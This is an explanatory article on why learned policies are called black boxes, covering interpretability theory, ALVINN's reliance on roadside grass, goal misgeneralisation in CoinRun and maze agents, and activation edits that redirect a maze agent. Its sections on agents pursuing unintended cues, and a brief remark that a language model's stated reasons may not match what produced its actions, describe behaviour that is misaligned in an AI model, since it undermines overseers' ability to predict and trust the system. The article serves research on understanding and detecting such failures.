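# The black-box criticism of deep learning and the explanation of learned policies

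## What a learned policy is and why it is called a black box

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The agent may be a car's control system, a program that plays a video game, or a language model with permission to run commands on a computer. A programmer can write such a rule by hand, such as "brake if the gap to the car ahead falls below ten metres". A learned policy instead comes from training, without anyone writing the rule down. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function in many small steps until the actions the function outputs score well by some measure.

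When that function is a deep neural network, critics call the policy a black box because people can record its inputs and outputs but cannot read off why a given observation led to a given action. The worry is largely practical, since people who are about to rely on a policy in an untested situation would like to know what its actions are based on. Some researchers reply that supposedly readable models can be just as hard to follow, and that human decision-makers are opaque too. Judging between these views requires some idea of what the network contains.

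### Inside a network

A neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, write this as x_l = g(W_l x_(l−1) + b_l), where x_l is the list of activations in layer l, W_l the table of weights, b_l the biases and g the fixed function. A very common choice for g is the rectifier, or ReLU, which returns the larger of zero and its input, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep.

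Engineers turn a network into a policy by feeding it an observation, such as the pixels of a camera image or the joint angles of a robot, and reading its output as an action. The policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state of the environment, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) writes these as π(s) = a and π(a|s), where s is the state and a is the action. Training changes only the network's weights and biases.

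Training by imitation starts from recordings of an expert. The recordings contain observations and actions but not the expert's reasons. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, trains the policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded observation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the basic version as a search for the policy that disagrees with the expert at the smallest share of recorded steps. In practice, engineers replace the count of disagreements with a smoother measure of error, so that a computer can work out which way to adjust each weight.

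Reinforcement learning does without the expert. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. What counts is the sum of rewards over time, so an action with a poor immediate result can still be the right one. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, handles this with a running estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it applies the update

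Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the new state, a′ ranges over the actions available there, γ discounts later rewards and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The experience points to 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.9. In a deep Q-network a neural network supplies the estimates, and the policy is to take the action with the highest one. Other algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In neither case does the reward carry any information about why an action was good.

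### Two units that brake a car

Non-linearity is the property that critics usually mention first, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show what it does. Let x1 be the distance in metres from a car to the left edge of its lane and x2 the distance to the right edge. The network computes

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1),

and the policy is to brake if f is above 2.

At (5, 1) the car is far to the right. The first unit has activation 4 and the second 0, so f is 4 and the car brakes. At (1, 5) the car is far to the left. The first unit has activation 0 and the second 4, so f is again 4. Raising x1 by one metre increases f to 5 in the first situation and reduces it to 3 in the second. The same change therefore favours braking in one situation and disfavours it in the other.

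A linear model cannot behave like this. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and one more metre of x1 changes that output by w1 wherever the car happens to be. Anyone who asks how much x1 matters gets a single number, with a sign, that holds everywhere. For f there is no such number: the weight on x1 is +1 on one side of the line x1 = x2 and −1 on the other. Averaging makes things worse. Over equal numbers of drifts to the left and to the right, the average effect of x1 is zero, although x1 affects f in every one of those situations. (How to divide the credit for one output among several inputs is a problem in its own right, and it comes back with the game agents and their saliency maps.)

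Choosing better weights cannot fix the linear model either. The rule requires braking at (5, 1) and (1, 5) but not at (3, 3), in the middle of the lane. Because (3, 3) is halfway between the other two points, a linear model's output there is the average of its outputs at those points. If both of those outputs are above the threshold for braking, the output at (3, 3) is too.

This network computes |x1 − x2|, the absolute difference between the car's two margins. A reader who has followed the last few paragraphs understands it completely, so nobody would call it a black box. With non-linearity we lose the single weight that described each input's effect, but non-linearity alone did not make the policy unreadable.

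### How many pieces a network has

The trouble may start when the pieces of a network's function multiply. The function f consists of two flat pieces joined along the line x1 = x2. Montúfar and colleagues call such a piece a linear region, meaning a maximal connected part of the input space on which the network's function is linear. Each region corresponds to a pattern of units that are on (positive) or off (zero), so a ReLU network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions, or a little over a million for 20 units.

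How close a network can get to its ceiling depends on its depth. With a single number as input, one hidden layer of 20 units can cut the number line into at most 21 regions, since each unit adds one kink. The same 20 units arranged in five layers of four can produce far more. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a 2023 survey, gives a construction in which the four units of the first layer combine into a zigzag of four straight strokes, each running across the full range from 0 to 1. The second layer therefore receives the full range four times and draws its own zigzag in each quarter of the input, which makes 16 strokes. L layers make 4^L strokes, so five layers make 1,024. Montúfar and colleagues describe each layer as folding the input space onto itself, so that whatever a later layer does is repeated in every part that was folded together.

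These results concern what carefully chosen weights can do. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) states a sufficient condition for exponential growth: if every layer cuts each existing region into at least C parts, L layers give at least C^L regions. There is little reason to expect an ordinary network to meet this condition. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows in proportion to the number of units, however the units are divided among layers. They then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with test accuracies of 95 to 98 per cent, and found that the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training.

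A specially constructed network of only 3n + 4 units can draw a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, so 34 units can produce 1,024 teeth. Hanin and Rolnick also found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network removes most of the sawtooth's linear pieces. Montúfar and colleagues had correctly pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of regions, but the change may have to be very small. Training is unlikely to find such weights by chance.

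In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) examined whether policies differ from image classifiers, using simulated bodies that learn to run, walk or swim. They trained networks of 18 sizes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four hidden layers, using proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They followed each body's path through the space of observations and counted the region boundaries it crossed. Training divided the space only moderately more finely along the paths the policy uses most, even though finer regions allow finer control. Along the finished policy's path, the number of crossings rose by about 50 per cent over training. The density of regions was again roughly proportional to the number of units, and depth had a small additional effect.

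The networks in that experiment were tiny by current standards and most of the tasks were repetitive gaits, so the exact figures may not hold for other networks and tasks. The result still counts against one popular version of the black-box criticism, which holds that deep networks are unreadable because they contain exponentially many linear regions. Within a region, the action is an exact linear function of the observation (plus a constant), and an engineer can compute that function by removing the weights of every unit that is off. This gives a short, exact formula for what the policy did at any single moment, but the formula holds only until the observation crosses the next boundary, and it doesn't explain why the boundary lies where it does.

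### Other sources of opacity

If non-linearity and the number of regions do not account for the opacity of real policies, the most obvious of the other causes is size. One of the digit-recognition networks that Hanin and Rolnick illustrate has 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 units. With ten outputs, one for each digit, it has 59,008 weights. A person doing one multiplication a second would need more than sixteen hours to process one image. Language models have billions of weights.

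A second source is that networks spread information over units. Even in the braking example, neither unit alone carries the quantity that matters. One is active when the car is too far right and the other when it is too far left, so only their sum gives the difference between the two margins whichever side of the lane the car is on. The sum is easy to spot with two units, but in a large network a feature such as "there is a pedestrian ahead" may correspond to a particular mixture of hundreds of activations, and each of those units also contributes to many other mixtures. Inspecting units one at a time can then miss the feature.

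A policy is also harder to understand when its inputs lack meaningful names. The braking network was easy to read partly because x1 and x2 had names. If they had been two unlabeled columns in a table, a reader could still have derived |x1 − x2|, but would not have known that the policy keeps a car in its lane. A pixel is identified by its row and column, which hardly help to express a reason for braking.

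These sources of opacity are independent of one another. A linear model with a hundred thousand unnamed inputs is still practically impossible to interpret, while a small non-linear network with named inputs can be easy to understand.

### Opaque to whom, transparent in what sense

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three kinds of opacity. Some systems are opaque because a company or a state keeps them secret. Some are opaque to people who lack the training to read code or mathematics. And some are opaque because machine learning works at a scale and produces results in a form that do not match the way people reason. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and education or expert help deals with lack of training. Neither does much about the third kind, because even the engineers who trained a large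 network and have all its weights may be unable to say why it produced a given output. The black-box criticism of deep learning concerns this third kind. Public debate mixes the three, and a demand that a company "open the black box" may only be a demand that it publish something.

Transparency, the opposite of opacity, also has several meanings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers repeatedly called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he set out to sort its meanings. He first distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

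He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can put into words, such as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150" for a node in a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests). Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

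The braking network is simulatable and decomposable, but a large image-based policy is neither, and its training also lacks algorithmic transparency. So far, this seems to support the critics' view.

By Lipton's definitions, linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, though critics of deep learning tend to assume they are. Simulatability, which requires that a person be able to contemplate the whole model at once, depends on size. A linear model for the handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and ten outputs, has 7,840 weights, and working through them at one multiplication a second takes over two hours, which is too long to meet that requirement. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The path from a tree's root to one decision may be short even when the whole tree is enormous, so a person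 might be able to follow any single decision without grasping the policy.

A linear model can also lose decomposability. To match a deep network's accuracy, engineers often have to give it elaborately constructed inputs, and the weight on an input that nobody can describe explains nothing. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, so people at least know what the inputs are. Even weights on familiar inputs need careful interpretation. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

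The objection is sound, but it shows only that the name of a model family does not guarantee anything about a model's interpretability. A given 59,008-weight network may still be less readable than a given ten-line rule, and Lipton does not claim that the two are equally readable. He recommends that anyone who calls a model interpretable say in which sense.

Post-hoc explanation covers verbal justifications, pictures of what a model responds to, and comparisons with similar cases ("this tumour looks a lot like these others"). Lipton observes that it is also the only kind of interpretability people have. A brain is not simulatable, and the process by which a person makes a decision may be separate from the one by which they explain it. Post-hoc explanation lets engineers keep an accurate, opaque model, but the explanations can be plausible and wrong. Lipton's example is university admissions,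 where officials have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" and critics have found that the decisions reflected racial or gender discrimination.

A readable model can still be wrong. Being able to read it may only make the fault easier to find, as it did with a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk.

### What a policy adds

Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model's answer for one case doesn't affect the next case. A policy's actions, however, change what it observes next. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, the car's camera records a different image a moment later.

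Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how an imitator's mistakes can compound. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert met, and acts for T steps. If the steps were independent, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But a first mistake may lead the imitator into a situation the expert never demonstrated, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, independent steps would give 0.1 mistakes on average, compared with about five if the first mistake makes every later action wrong. The general upper bound is T²ε, which is ten here, and on some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of T.

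Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the data. The error then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from a single mistake.

Foster and colleagues later showed that much of the quadratic growth comes from how earlier analyses measured error. With a logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the expert did, plain behaviour cloning achieves linear growth for a deterministic expert. They assume that the candidate policies include the expert's and that the same rule applies at every step. If the total reward has a fixed range however long the task lasts, the error no longer grows with the task's length. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth remains in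 the worst case.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are a harder case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable and tends to damp disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this to mean that no change to the learning procedure alone will remove the problem. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid the problem, and finds that demonstrations with good coverage do avoid it. When Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a simulated walking robot, whose actions are continuous, performance did not get worse as the task got longer. This is compatible with the proof, because exponential growth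 is the worst case and need not be typical. People have to run a particular policy to find out which result it resembles.

An explanation that fits a policy's actions in the expert's recorded situations may fail in the situations that the policy's own actions create, which are the ones that matter once the policy is in use.

Explaining an action can also require looking at the course of action it belongs to. A car may brake on an empty road, for example, because there is a bend two hundred metres ahead. Such cases are routine in reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to increase the sum of future rewards. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents trained this way, therefore sorts them by what they explain: a single action in a given situation, a particular sequence of interactions, or the policy as a whole. An explanation of one may be useless for understanding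 another, since even a complete account of a single braking decision does not tell a buyer how the car drives in general.

Among papers on whole policies, Saulières counts 54 whose methods train a policy in readable form from the start, such as rules or a small tree, and 34 whose methods leave the opaque policy unchanged and fit a readable imitation to it. The second approach always raises the question of how faithful the imitation is.

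### Five questions about a learned policy

"Why did it do that?" can thus ask for quite different things. Five questions separate them:

1. What does the policy do?
2. What do its actions depend on?
3. How does the network compute them?
4. How did training produce the policy?
5. What reasons does the system itself state?

We can answer the first question by watching the policy, though only for the situations we observe. Testing the braking network at a few dozen positions in the lane would show that it brakes near either edge and not in the middle. Observation alone often cannot settle the second question. If every road in the test has a white line along the edge and a kerb just beyond it, a camera-based policy could be responding to either, and it would behave the same way in both cases. To find out, somebody has to paint out the line and see whether the car still brakes. A deliberate change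 of this kind, to the input or to the activations inside the network, is called an intervention.

The third question goes further, because different computations can give the same behaviour. Consider a second braking network, with three hidden units:

h(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2).

Whenever both distances are zero or more, h equals f. At (5, 1), h is 8 − 5 + 1 = 4, and at (1, 5) it is 0 − 1 + 5 = 4. No test or intervention that keeps the readings valid can distinguish the two networks. Suppose a faulty sensor subtracts six metres from both readings, so that a car at (1, 5) reports (−5, −1). The first network still outputs 4, and the car brakes. The second outputs 0, and the car drives on. Only someone who had examined the computation, or happened to test that fault, would have known that the networks differ.

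The fourth question is which demonstrations, rewards, starting weights and order of data produced the policy. A network could have learned the braking policy by copying a driver who brakes near the edges, or by finding through trial and error that braking there avoids a penalty. The training method can affect the resulting network. When Cohan and colleagues trained networks to imitate policies that had come from reinforcement learning, the imitators crossed markedly fewer region boundaries than the originals and did not show the same rise in density during training. They suggest that either early experience or the starting weights may shape the regions, but do not determine which.

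The fifth question applies to systems that produce language, not to the braking network, which outputs one number. Lipton describes an early case in which one model learned by reinforcement to choose actions, and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, learned to turn the first model's internal state into a spoken-style explanation. The second model could therefore become very good at sounding like a player explaining a move, whether or not the explanation matched what had produced the move. In a language model, the same network chooses the action and writes the reasons, often after written working called a chain of thought. This removes the second model, but the written reasons still need to be tested for faithfulness.

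## A driving network and two game agents that followed the wrong cue

In three systems, the trained policy relied on a cue its trainers did not intend. A van steered by the grass beside the road, a video-game character ran past the coin it was supposed to collect, and a mouse in a maze often headed for the corner where the cheese used to be. All three did well in training because following the wrong cue there led to the same actions as following the right one.

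### The van and the grass

Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, described ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which learned to steer a van by imitating a person at the wheel. The network was small. A computer reduced each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 inputs. These fed four hidden units, and the hidden units fed 30 outputs that stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered towards the middle of the most active group of outputs. Waibel, in *ALVINN*, a set of lecture slides, counts 3,994 weights with the biases included, so a person doing one multiplication a second could work through an image in a little over an hour. (Pomerleau's first version had 45 outputs and took a second image from a laser range finder.)

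Training took about four minutes of driving. Pomerleau explains in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back to it. He had the computer shift and rotate each image in 14 ways, as if the van stood up to 0.6 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. For each altered image, the computer calculated the arc that would bring the van back to the driver's path. If driving straight on for a distance l would leave the van a distance d to the side of its target, the arc has the radius r = (l² + d²)/2d. With l at 20 metres and d at one metre, the radius is about 200 metres. DAgger later dealt with the lack of recovery examples by asking the expert for more answers.

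The 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts how in 1991 the vehicle suddenly swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau avoided a crash by grabbing the wheel. His thesis evidently describes the same failure. A network trained on two miles of a four-lane divided highway drove the vehicle for about four miles. It then reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and veered so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

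Scientific American credits the diagnosis to extensive tests of the network's responses to different images. The thesis shows that Pomerleau also examined the weights. Each hidden unit had one weight per pixel, so he could print its 960 weights as a picture with the same layout as the camera image. The pictures showed large weights in the upper corners, while the network largely ignored the centre and bottom of the image. Throughout the training stretch, the upper left corner had contained only grass, which appeared as a dark triangle. The triangle was bigger when the van was further left and needed to steer further right, so the triangle's size was a good guide to the correct direction.

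Pomerleau also measured how far the network's steering differed from a human driver's on 180 images of the highway. On the 32 images with a guardrail on the left, the average error was more than twice as large as on the whole set. Because these images came from a real road, they may have differed from the others in more than the guardrail, so they would be weak evidence on their own, but they are much stronger when combined with the evidence from the network's weights. The network responded to the brightness of certain pixels rather than to grass itself, and a guardrail makes those pixels bright where grass had made them dark.

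He first tried to fix this by adding random noise to every pixel of the training images, a common way to stop a network from relying on quirks of its data. The networks trained this way steered worse than the original. The noise hid thin features such as lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the networks relied even more on the grass.

He then wrote a program that altered the image three out of every four times it was presented. Each time, it changed one coherent region, usually near an upper corner. It might turn the grass from dark to light, or insert a shape that looked like a passing car. The correct steering direction stayed the same, so the appearance of the roadside no longer predicted it. The resulting network had small weights in the upper corners, and its hidden units mainly detected the line on the left of the lane. The steering error on the guardrail images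 was no longer significantly different from the error on the whole set. The network's best run on the same highway was 21.2 miles, including the bridge, and ended only when the width of the road changed.

Pomerleau doubted that more driving would have fixed the problem, because bridges are rare. A network that uses the grass steers slightly better on thousands of ordinary images and badly on the few that show bridges, so its total error can be lower than that of a network that ignores the grass.

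Grass was one of several false cues. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right, a network drove well in one direction but swerved from side to side in the other, because the ditch was now on the left. Another false cue came from the training method, which shifted images and left blank pixels at one edge. The program at first filled these by smearing the picture sideways. The length of the smear indicated the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and then performed poorly on real images, which have no smears. Filling the gap more realistically cut the average steering error by 37 per cent.

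Pomerleau presented this work as an answer to the black-box criticism and wrote that neural networks "are not just black boxes". He had a good case for ALVINN, because he found the fault, explained it and removed it, and the explanation predicted which images would cause trouble. He also admitted that pictures of weights give only a rough account. One hidden unit in a network for single-lane roads had large weights along the right-hand edge of the image that did not fit his interpretation. The method also depended on having four hidden units connected directly to the pixels. The maze network discussed below has almost 900 times as many weights, and it has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

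### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether game-playing agents can cope with levels they have not seen before. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past a series of obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or after 1,000 steps, and only the coin brings a reward. A program can generate any number of different levels, so memorising a few does not help.

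Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. An agent that died or got stuck would instead show a failure of capability.

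An agent can often get the displaced coin without aiming for it, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level and a character that keeps moving right will run into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin 59.13 per cent of the time, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent of levels. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could be due simply to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would touch the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, even when training had always put it at the end of the level, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

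When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it, and random placement in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) confirmed the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level, and so never near the start, learned to collect coins anywhere.

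This seems to conflict with Pomerleau's warning that rare counterexamples may not be enough. But a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward for that level, while a driving network that uses the grass gains a little accuracy nearly everywhere. Pomerleau also argued for his warning without testing a longer training route. The number of counterexamples a policy needs probably depends on how much it gains from the false cue the rest of the time.

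The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right, because in training the coin had always stood next to that wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

The wall did affect the critic, a second output that the training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve the policy, called the actor. On 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the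 wall, but the actor kept the agent moving. Someone who had examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall and predicted its behaviour wrongly.

### Cheese near the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later ignored cheese placed elsewhere and went to the corner. They trained 15 networks, each with the cheese placed randomly within a square region at that corner, and varied the region's size from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they kept using the corner as a cue until the region was quite large.

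Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of the network trained with the 5-by-5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters (weights and biases), receives a 64-by-64 colour image, and chooses between moving in four directions and staying put. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the training region and there was a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split.

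The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. "It goes to the corner" therefore describes this policy poorly, though it fits the networks trained with the two smallest regions, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to test whether features of a maze predicted which way the agent would go. Three features were stable predictors: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were greater. Predictions based on these features were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

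That is a real improvement, but it still gets about one maze in six wrong. The most interesting feature is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Because of the walls, this distance doesn't affect how long the walk takes, so an agent that only collected its reward as fast as possible would ignore it. Mini and colleagues suggest that the agent is drawn to cheese it sees nearby. The evidence for this is thin, as they partly acknowledge. Accuracy falls only to 81.7 per cent without the feature, and among the 13 networks they compared, its weight was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

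Statistics of this kind show what the actions depend on. To see how the network computes them, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations, with one value for each location in the image, so the layer has 32,768 activations. They could see by eye that the high values in 11 of the channels followed the cheese when it moved. This was only a correlation, since a network can carry information that it does not use.

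They therefore replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by recording where the cheese is, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, and activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved to that location. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. The changes in the same-place case mean that the channels also affect behaviour in some way unrelated to the cheese's location.

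A second measurement made that remainder look bigger. Over the first 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities across all open squares, and ran the same test on 11 other channels chosen at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

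Only the cheese-tracking channels had a greater effect when the cheese was somewhere else, which supports the hypothesis. But about 70 per cent of that effect (0.88 out of 1.26) remained even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues concede that the figures are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few crucial ones, and the results at the decision squares suggest that this happened. The safest reading is that the 11 channels carry the cheese's location, which the policy uses, but also do other things.

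### Redirecting the mouse

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, editing them should send the agent to a false location. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the channels, number 55, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding place in the maze, though targets far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

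They scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the shortest path to the target, which gives a typical probability per step rather than a success rate. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all target squares was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3 per cent of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. The edits raised the score at every distance from the usual route, but placing real cheese on the target square raised it more. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find.

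The researchers also recorded the layer's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, and subtracted one set from the other to get a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the activations as the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese in a test of 100 mazes. Adding the vector had no effect. They built a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing the original maze with a version in which the path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding that vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely.

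### Why success could not separate the cues

The three cases have a common structure. Suppose a policy acts on a score s = a·x + b·y, where x is the cue its trainers intended and y is one they overlooked. If x and y are equal in every training situation, then s = (a + b)·x, and training can determine only the sum of a and b. A policy with a = 1 and b = 0 gets the same reward as one with a = 0 and b = 1, or one with a = b = 0.5, and longer training on the same kind of situation doesn't distinguish them. In a situation where x is 1 and y is 0, their scores are 1, 0 and 0.5.

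The argument also applies to real networks, which are not linear, and to real cues, which rarely coincide so perfectly. When several policies earn the same or nearly the same reward in training, something other than the reward must determine which one the network learns. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to follow whichever cue is easier to learn, for example because it is simpler or because the agent encounters it more often. In CoinRun, "keep moving right" applies throughout a level, whereas the coin appears only at the end.

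An intervention shows which cue a network follows by separating cues that normally occur together. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and Mini and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of the cheese's location. For ALVINN, the cues first separated during driving, at some risk to the people in the vehicle, before Pomerleau began to alter his images deliberately. Making the same changes during training can also remedy the problem, as it did with the altered roadsides and the randomly placed coins.

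But an intervention can only separate alternatives that somebody has thought of. Moving the coin showed whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level, but not whether it was running towards the wall. The permeable wall ruled that out, but other descriptions may fit all the results equally well. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time (in 102 trials). Before that test, few people would have asked whether the colour or the shape mattered, because "it finds the yellow line" would have seemed a complete description. A cue can also be a means to the reward rather than just something near it. In another game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and they learned to collect keys because keys were scarce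 during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to gather all of them, including keys they could never use, before opening the last chests.

Interventions may also produce situations so unusual that the response is weak evidence of how the network normally operates. Mini and colleagues chose the value +5.5 by trying a range of strengths and keeping what worked, so the edit shows that channel 55 can steer the agent, but not that it usually does. Replacing activations with those from another maze is a fairer test in this respect, because the network itself produced the values. Even so, one maze's cheese channels may never occur with another maze's walls in normal operation.

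### What "it wants the corner" leaves out

Descriptions in terms of goals come naturally here, and they can be useful. Anyone who knows that an agent "wants the corner" can predict roughly where it will go in a maze they have never seen. Langosco and colleagues gave this way of speaking a precise form by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward R:

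p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R).

The quantity p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing a reward R would take the path τ, weighted by R's prior plausibility, η(R), and summed over all the rewards under consideration. The other explanation, p_dev(τ), does the same for mechanical policies without a goal, called devices. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low in the new situation and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

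Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid. For a policy that walked efficiently to where the goal used to be, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.0674. So the formula can distinguish a policy heading for the wrong place from one that is broken. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments. The definition is also limited because τ is a record of behaviour, so a network that plans a route to the corner and a table that lists the right move for every square get the same result if they take the same path.

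The cheese vector shows how describing a mechanism as a goal can be wrong. Subtracting the vector makes the agent pass up the cheese, and Mini and colleagues conclude that this probably happens because the network stops registering cheese at a particular location. In several mazes, the agent behaved just as it did when the experimenters removed the cheese from the image, though in at least one maze the two behaviors differed. The vector also worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A vector that set how strongly the agent wants cheese should work wherever the cheese is, and one would expect adding it to have the opposite effect of subtracting it.

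Mini and colleagues identified channels for the cheese's location but none for the corner, and they only hypothesize that the network tracks a "priority" for going there. The network might store the corner as a destination and work out a route, or it might have a collection of local habits, such as favouring upward and rightward turns, that usually lead there. Both would produce similar behaviour in many mazes. The behaviour should differ in a maze whose only route to the corner begins by leading away from it, because local habits would tend to take the agent into a dead end.

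## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

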